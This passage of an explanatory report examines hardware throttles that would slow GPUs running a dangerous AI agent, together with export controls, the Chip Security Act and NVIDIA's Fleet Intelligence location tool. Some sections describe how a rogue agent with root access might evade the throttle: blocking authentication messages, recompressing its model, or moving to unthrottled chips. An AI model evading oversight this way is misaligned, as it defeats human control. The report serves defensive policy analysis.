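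The H200 result probably understates the effect on a busy server. The models were small, at about 4 billion parameters, and the GPU was idle more than half the time, waiting for the host to issue instructions. At a lower clock, the GPU's work could take longer and fill that idle time without delaying the answer. In longer runs with many simultaneous requests, some models needed a faster clock.

### The four mechanisms

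Ma and colleagues chose three mechanisms that mainly slow prefill and one that mainly slows decode.

The first reduces the usable size of the L2 cache. A cache is divided into sets, and each piece of data belongs to one set but can occupy any of several places in it, called ways. The simulated A100 has 16 ways in each set. At its strongest setting, the throttle closes 14 of them to new data. Data already in the closed ways remains usable, which keeps the circuit simple but delays the full effect. Removing whole sets would also shrink the cache, but it would change which set each piece of data belongs to, and in the simulation it made performance fall unevenly.

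Another mechanism, the one aimed at decode, delays each request for a chosen number of cycles before it reaches the cache. In the example design, the delay can be up to 1,600 cycles.

The response-rate limiter controls how fast data leaves the cache. A counter issues a credit at fixed intervals, and each response needs a credit before it can leave, so longer intervals let fewer responses out.

The last mechanism restricts access to shared memory. This memory has 32 banks, and each can normally serve one request per cycle. The throttle groups the banks and makes each group take turns, so at the strongest setting the 32 banks can serve only four requests at once.

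| Mechanism | Main target | Largest loss | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer L2 cache ways | Prefill | 80% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Longer L2 cache delay | Decode | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure |
| Slower L2 cache responses | Prefill | 66% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | Prefill | 63% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, so the four mechanisms together add about 3 kilobytes of storage, plus some other logic. The added hardware is small because the mechanisms adapt circuits that chip designers already understand. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, for example, restricts which cache ways a program can use so that one program does not displace another's data.

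The figure for the cache delay may be too low, because it allows for only one delayed request in each of the cache's 40 banks. If further requests have to queue behind that one, the mechanism will limit how much data the cache can supply as well as delay it, and prefill might lose more than 3%. Giving each bank room for 100 requests would avoid much of the queueing but would take about a million flip-flops, which is still a small part of a GPU with tens of billions of transistors.

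The mechanisms also differ in how easy they are to adjust. Increasing the cache delay or lowering the response rate reduces speed roughly in proportion. Closing cache ways has little effect until the cache becomes too small for the data in use, and then speed falls sharply, which makes an intermediate speed harder to set.

### Slowing a whole request

Each mechanism leaves at least one phase nearly unaffected or much less affected, so an operator would need to combine them. The table applies the simulated losses to a hypothetical 100-second request, with 20 seconds of prefill and 80 seconds of decode.

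| Throttle | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 s | 80 s | 100 s |
| Fewer cache ways | 100 s | 82 s | 182 s |
| Longer cache delay | 21 s | 400 s | 421 s |
| Both | About 100 s | About 400 s | About 500 s |

The boundary between the phases also moves. Ma and colleagues varied the number of tokens the GPU processed together from 128 to 4,096. The cache delay worked well at the lower end and the other three mechanisms at the upper end, with the crossover somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A server that mixes new prompts with half-finished answers can fall on either side of the crossover, so the throttle could not rely on one mechanism even if the server mostly does decode.

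Two mechanisms that target the same phase usually have a smaller combined effect than their separate effects suggest, because once one resource has become the bottleneck, restricting another makes less difference. Ma and colleagues found exceptions, such as combining fewer cache ways with slower main memory, but all of them involve changes to main memory that they did not choose for the final design.

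### How quickly it takes effect

The circuits can switch to a new level in one cycle, but the workload takes longer to settle at its new speed. Closing cache ways is the slowest to take full effect, at about 80,000 cycles. Ma and colleagues give this as about 50 milliseconds on an A100 running at 1,410 MHz, but the correct figure is much shorter:

80,000 ÷ 1,410,000,000 ≈ 0.000057 seconds, or 57 microseconds

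The shared-memory throttle settles in about 3.5 microseconds, and the response-rate limiter takes up to 5.

Those settling times come from tests on prefill. When Ma and colleagues tested the cache delay in decode, instructions per cycle did not fully show the slowdown. The GPU kept issuing instructions at a similar rate for much of the run, and the lost time accumulated at the end as a few remaining instructions waited for data. The total running time still increased as expected, but the decode test gave no settling time to compare with the others.

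### Effects on other software

Ma and colleagues tested the mechanisms on six programs from NVIDIA's sample code, covering scientific computing, graphics and file conversion. These programs generally slowed far less than the language-model calculations. The exception was a scientific program that relies heavily on shared memory, which slowed more when the throttle restricted that memory. Switching off processor cores, by contrast, slowed nearly all the programs.

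Six sample programs at their default settings are a narrow test. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) studied a different cause of lost cache space, duplicated data in GPUs made of several connected parts. On these GPUs, a program that analyses networks performed 23% worse than it would on a hypothetical undivided GPU, and an image-recognition model called ResNet-50 performed 20.7% worse. A throttle that closed seven-eighths of the cache might slow such programs considerably more.

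The cache throttles also cannot target individual programs. They affect the whole chip, and they slow some kinds of work more than others only because that work needs the cache more. If one GPU is serving a dangerous agent and 100 ordinary customers, all of them will wait longer. The shared-memory throttle could work on individual multiprocessors, which would help if the agent and the customers were using different ones. But servers often process requests for the same model together, so the agent and the customers may share multiprocessors.

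### How reliable is the simulation?

Nobody has manufactured a GPU with this throttle, and the reported losses come from a simulator, Accel-Sim. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) compared the simulator's predictions with four real GPUs from the A100's generation, but not the A100 itself. Across 143 benchmarks, the simulator's average error in running time was between 28% and 32%. On one GPU, the error was at least 100% in ten benchmarks.

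Such errors matter less when comparing a simulated GPU with a slowed copy of the same GPU, since an error that affects both equally cancels out. Misidentifying the bottleneck is a more serious error, because the choice of mechanism depends on it.

Pan and colleagues adapted the older Accel-Sim to resemble an H100 and found that its running times for modern matrix-multiplication code were off by 46%. On a set of scientific programs, the simulator's count of reads from the L2 cache, which three of the four throttles act on, was off by 85%. These errors arose partly because the simulator lacked features that NVIDIA introduced after the A100, so they give more reason to doubt that the A100 results apply to newer GPUs than to doubt the results themselves.

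Pan and colleagues also built a more accurate version, with an average error of 13.5% on the H100. Their findings partly support the throttle's design. In their simulations, prefill could absorb the extra delay between the parts of a divided GPU, and decode lost little when the effective cache became smaller. Pan and colleagues did not simulate an eightfold increase in cache delay, so their results do not directly test the 80% loss in decode.

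That result, more than the others, needs testing on current hardware. Newer GPUs have units that fetch data in the background while other units calculate, which could hide some of the delay. Ma and colleagues expect the throttle to remain effective because the data still has to pass through the same memory system, but they say the exact losses may change.

One of the mechanisms, the shared-memory throttle, has also been tested outside Accel-Sim. In *The AI Kill Switch*, an undergraduate thesis from the same Princeton project, Malek (2026) designed and tested it in register-transfer-level code, the detailed description that engineers use to produce a circuit. This is better evidence that the circuit can work, but not that it would slow a complete AI system by the predicted amount.

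### Can software get around the throttle?

Ma and colleagues claim that software cannot circumvent the physical limits they describe. If the circuits work as designed and software has no connection to their controls, root access is not enough to turn them off. An AI agent could still notice that its answers were taking longer, and might conclude that someone had become suspicious.

Software might recover some of the lost speed. For example, an agent might rewrite its calculations to use less of the restricted resource. Ma and colleagues argue that the code they simulated already adapts to the available hardware and that little room for improvement would remain after a cut. This is plausible, but they do not describe a test in which expert programmers or an AI model tried to improve the code on a throttled chip.

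They also argue that an agent forced to use a simpler model has lost capability, as intended. How much it has lost depends on the replacement model. Developers can often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which reduces the data it has to move with only a small loss of quality. The throttle therefore guarantees that the AI system has less access to a resource, but not that its capability falls by a fixed amount.

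Even if nobody can alter the circuits, some physical attacks are still possible. Petrie notes that a brief electrical disturbance can sometimes make a circuit skip a security check without permanently changing it. A throttle that relies on a single module to check commands would need protection against this.

### Getting the signal to the chip

Ma and colleagues leave the method of authenticating an outside command to other work, including Petrie's research on off-switches.

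Joey Forzani, one of the paper's co-authors, developed a possible method. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) proposes a small module that watches data moving from the GPU's cache to memory. An outside monitor sends a 64-byte encrypted message, which the module checks with a secret key stored on the chip. The module also uses a counter to reject copies of earlier messages. Authentication takes about 1,376 cycles, or roughly one microsecond at the A100's clock speed. Forzani tested the circuit in code on two small GPU designs, not on a manufactured chip.

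The message passes through the system it is supposed to restrain, so an agent that controls the software might recognise it and keep it from reaching the GPU. Forzani tried disguising the message as ordinary sentences, with hidden data that would emerge only after a language model processed their meaning. Statistical analysis could still detect the sentences, and decoding them produced a different pattern of GPU activity from normal use.

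Petrie avoids the problem by making permission expire. Similarly, a GPU could stay at its slow setting unless it was regularly authorised to run faster, so an agent would gain nothing by blocking messages. This would bring back the disadvantages of licensing, though a failed renewal would slow legitimate machines instead of stopping them.

Forzani's design stores a secret key on the chip, and a person with the chip and a specialist laboratory might be able to extract that key and use it to send commands. Petrie's main design avoids this risk by storing only a public key on the chip.

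### Who decides when to slow the chip?

A valid command is useful only if someone or something detects the danger. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's staff have up to 30 minutes after an alert to identify a false alarm before they must pause the activity. That is about 30 million times as long as the slowest throttle takes to settle, so a faster circuit would add almost nothing to safety.

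A throttle triggered by an alarm also cannot help when monitoring misses an attack completely. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. These attacks were designed to test the system, so the results do not measure how often it would miss real ones.

A throttle could limit an agent's work between an alert and a human decision. If an alert automatically slowed a GPU to 20% of its normal speed, an agent would complete about six minutes of full-speed computation during a 30-minute investigation. When the evidence is weak, a company might accept a throttle more readily than an automatic shutdown, because a false alarm would only slow its customers' work.

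The delay would be smaller for an agent that spends much of its time elsewhere. Suppose half of a ten-hour task consists of GPU calculations and the rest consists of waiting for websites, compiling software and running tests on an ordinary processor. If the GPU becomes five times slower, the whole task takes

5 + (5 × 5) = 30 hours

which is only three times as long. An agent that already has a stolen password and a plan may need only a few more tokens to delete a company's files, and a throttle would delay that command by seconds.

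### Chips without the throttle

A throttle, like a quota, cannot restrain an AI system that moves its work to chips that have no throttle. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner.

Where inspectors do control the building, cutting its power is a simpler last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can shut down all the chips in a monitored facility from one point. Unlike a power cut, a throttle could slow an AI system while letting some other work continue. In an emergency where stopping everything is acceptable, inspectors could cut the power without needing a new chip.

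Chipmakers would also have to agree to build the mechanism or be legally required to. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches and backdoors in hardware "create single points of failure". Ma and colleagues' throttle would not fully disable a chip, but someone who stole its key could slow other people's computers. Because the throttle has no software interface, the owners could see that a GPU was slow but would have no direct way to check whether the throttle was the cause.

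## What do export rules and chipmakers require today?

US export rules set a performance threshold for AI chips, and a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell a faster chip to certain countries. NVIDIA responded by designing slower versions for China. The rules do not require chipmakers to build a compute ceiling into their chips. Congress is considering a bill that would require security mechanisms in exported chips to check their location, not their speed.

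### How the rules measure a chip

The rules use a figure called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak throughput with the length of the numbers it processes:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The throughput is the dense rate, without the doubling for sparsity. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, the calculation is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the export rules use the highest value.

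The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sorted AI chips into two simplified categories. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs to the upper one, and an H100 has more than three times that. To bring an H100 below the threshold by clock speed alone, NVIDIA would have to hold its Tensor Cores under

1,830 MHz × 4,800 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 555 MHz

or about 30% of their normal maximum.

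Even then, the chip would fall into the lower category, which includes chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density at a TPP just below 4,800 would be about 5.9. To escape both categories, the H100 would need a TPP below 2,400, or about 15% of its normal TPP.

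### Does a software or firmware cap count?

A clock cap in the operating system does not lower a chip's TPP. TPP is based on the highest throughput theoretically possible, which the Bureau assumes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If an administrator locks an H100 to 500 MHz, its TPP is still about 15,800. If a cap lowered TPP, the rule would be easy to evade, because the buyer could remove the cap on arrival.

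A firmware limit that the manufacturer sets before sale is a harder case. NVIDIA could give the slowed chip a new name and a brochure with lower figures, then argue that those figures are its theoretical maximum. The Bureau could reply that the silicon is capable of more. The definition does not settle the question because it does not mention firmware limits.

The 2022 version of the rule included a criterion for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It applied both to chips that reached the threshold and to chips that someone could program to reach it. The Bureau has since dropped this criterion, which concerned data links rather than arithmetic, but it suggests that the Bureau would be reluctant to accept a limit that reprogramming could remove. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on firmware would be wise to ask for an official classification first. Fuses would give it a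 stronger case because they are permanent.

### Slower chips for China

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic and link speed. NVIDIA therefore kept the arithmetic at full speed and slowed the links in the A800 and H800, the export versions of the A100 and H100.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
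| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 900 GB/s |

Slower links mainly affect jobs split across many chips, such as training a large model. The 2023 rule removed the link-speed test, so the A800 and H800 needed export licences too. NVIDIA then introduced the H20, which has fast links but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, giving it a TPP of just under 2,400.

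NVIDIA has said less about how it enforces these limits. When it announced the A800, it said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the US limit. That statement could describe either a fuse or firmware that only NVIDIA can sign. The specifications for the H800 and H20 list the reduced speeds but don't explain how NVIDIA enforces them.

NVIDIA probably limited the H20 mainly by reducing the number of working arithmetic units or the work each one does per cycle, rather than by slowing the clock. An H100 would have to run at about 274 MHz to match the H20's arithmetic speed, and a clock that slow would probably slow decode (generating output) as well as prefill (processing the prompt). Yet *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference, or running a trained model.

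The H20's advantage probably comes from its memory, which supplies about 4 trillion bytes per second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. This 19% difference is close to the one IFP gives. TPP does not measure memory speed, so a chip can be well below the threshold and still be very good at decode.

In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export NVIDIA's H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips to China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves. If NVIDIA could have restored the chips to full speed with new firmware, it might have sold them elsewhere as something closer to an H100. The expected loss is therefore weak evidence that the H20's limit is permanent.

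The government changed course in December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. The Commerce Department then moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The approval did not cover NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Newsday.

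The government put conditions on sales of the H200 instead of asking for a slower chip. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25% tariff, a volume cap, third-party testing and strict customer checks. None of these conditions restricts what a buyer's administrator can do with a chip after delivery.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A company in China can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A licence is also required if the data centre's customers are based elsewhere but their ultimate parent is based in one of these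 countries. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that "significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several linked ones. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

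TPP is a rate, so this threshold limits how much capacity customers can use at once but not how long they can use it. 758 H100s running at their peak for a year would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Lowering the clocks would presumably not let a data centre offer more chips, because TPP depends on a chip's theoretical peak. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to raise in the public consultation, which ends in January 2027.

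The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes does not include a new TPP threshold for individual chips or a change to the H200 policy.

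The government can also limit the number of chips. The regulations, in an August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, require applicants for AI chip licences to state the total TPP of each item and submit a purchase order. The Bureau generally licenses no more chips than the order specifies. Enforcement depends on paperwork and on what exporters know about their customers, so it isn't affected by who has root on the servers. But the rules also depend on the chips staying at the locations listed in the paperwork.

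### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a bill meant to detect when someone has smuggled an advanced chip to a forbidden destination. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By mid-November, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

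On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico, does not name the bills. It says committee members still want them included in the defence bill, so their inclusion was not yet certain.

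The March version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, defined as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce would choose among these types, which differ greatly in how well they withstand a privileged operator.

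| Mechanism | What a privileged operator could do |
|---|---|
| Software on the server | Stop it or alter its reports |
| Signed firmware | Block its messages, but not rewrite it without the key |
| Hardware in the chip | Block its messages, but not change the circuits without a physical attack |
| On-site inspection | Move chips between visits |

The bill targets people who buy chips under false pretences, and they or their customers will usually have root access. A software-only mechanism would therefore be weakest against the people it is supposed to catch. The deadline might still favour software, because Commerce would have to use techniques that were feasible when the law took effect, and software is easier to add to existing chips than new circuitry.

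The bill partly makes up for this by requiring companies to tell the Bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when there is evidence of tampering. An administrator who turned off the software would leave a gap in the records that someone had to explain. The requirement would help much less against an administrator who sent convincing false reports.

One of the bill's options is a "ping", a message that the chip has to answer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

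200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

An administrator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method works only if the reply carries a signature from a key inside the chip, because otherwise a different computer near the approved address could answer instead.

Rehman, who has no legal background, criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman also objects to the slow timetable for stronger mechanisms. Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so they might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. It could also decide not to require them.

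None of this would limit a chip's speed. An H100 that proved it was in an approved country could run without any ceiling.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that could serve as one of these mechanisms. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for the Bureau's audits. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. NVIDIA also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check the chips were still there.

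NVIDIA's technical documentation shows that this is mostly ordinary software, although Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, calls it "hardware-level location tracking". The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting*, the agent can be installed directly on the operating system or run through Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. NVIDIA's *Architecture* places the agent above the GPU driver and NVIDIA's monitoring tools, which supply its data about the chip. Installing the agent requires root privileges, according to NVIDIA's instructions, and an administrator with those privileges could also remove it.

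On Blackwell and Rubin chips, the Fleet Intelligence agent can collect an attestation in which the GPU signs measurements of its own configuration. An NVIDIA service compares these measurements with the expected values daily or on demand. Someone with root access can stop the agent from sending the attestation but cannot forge the GPU's signature without its key. According to NVIDIA, Hopper chips work with Fleet Intelligence but do not support this attestation. The records for an H100, H200 or H20 therefore depend on software that the operator controls.

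A valid attestation shows that a genuine GPU has the expected firmware, but not where the GPU is. Fleet Intelligence determines location using data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The site visits are a useful second check because they do not depend on the server's software.

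Fleet Intelligence, an optional service NVIDIA introduced in December 2025, cannot impose a compute ceiling. NVIDIA said at the time that the service only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, NVIDIA could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip, though the data might help the company work out how the chip was smuggled.

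The agent could help an owner make its own staff keep to a cap. It reports power use and the reasons a GPU is slowing down, so a head office might notice that a local administrator had raised a power limit.

The system also covers only a small share of AI chips. NVIDIA says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in a worldwide estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. The new requirement will increase that share. A neocloud that refuses may find it hard to buy more chips from NVIDIA, but that risk is less of a deterrent to a smuggler who buys from middlemen.

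Some sellers seem willing to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, says the company will adopt Nvidia's tool if that helps customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worries that the new licence rules will slow sales to honest customers who have already passed background checks.

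### What chipmakers say in public and in private

In August 2025, NVIDIA said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). NVIDIA's main argument was that hackers could use these features too.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, made a different objection to the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement the requirements. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

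Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from NVIDIA, which did not respond to requests for comment. The account is still plausible, because less than three weeks later NVIDIA made a location tool compulsory for some customers. The association may also have been thinking of a mechanism that works on every company's chips and resists an owner with root access, which is much harder to build than a check on the location of cooperative customers' chips.

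NVIDIA also had political reasons to act. It announced the requirement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, where members wanted answers about reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). NVIDIA now also supports legislation to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis.

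NVIDIA can support location checks and still oppose kill switches, because a tool that only reports data cannot turn off a chip. But a bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027 would conflict with NVIDIA's position. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This is similar to the operating licences that CNAS and Petrie propose, and NVIDIA's argument about hackers applies to it much more directly than to Fleet Intelligence.
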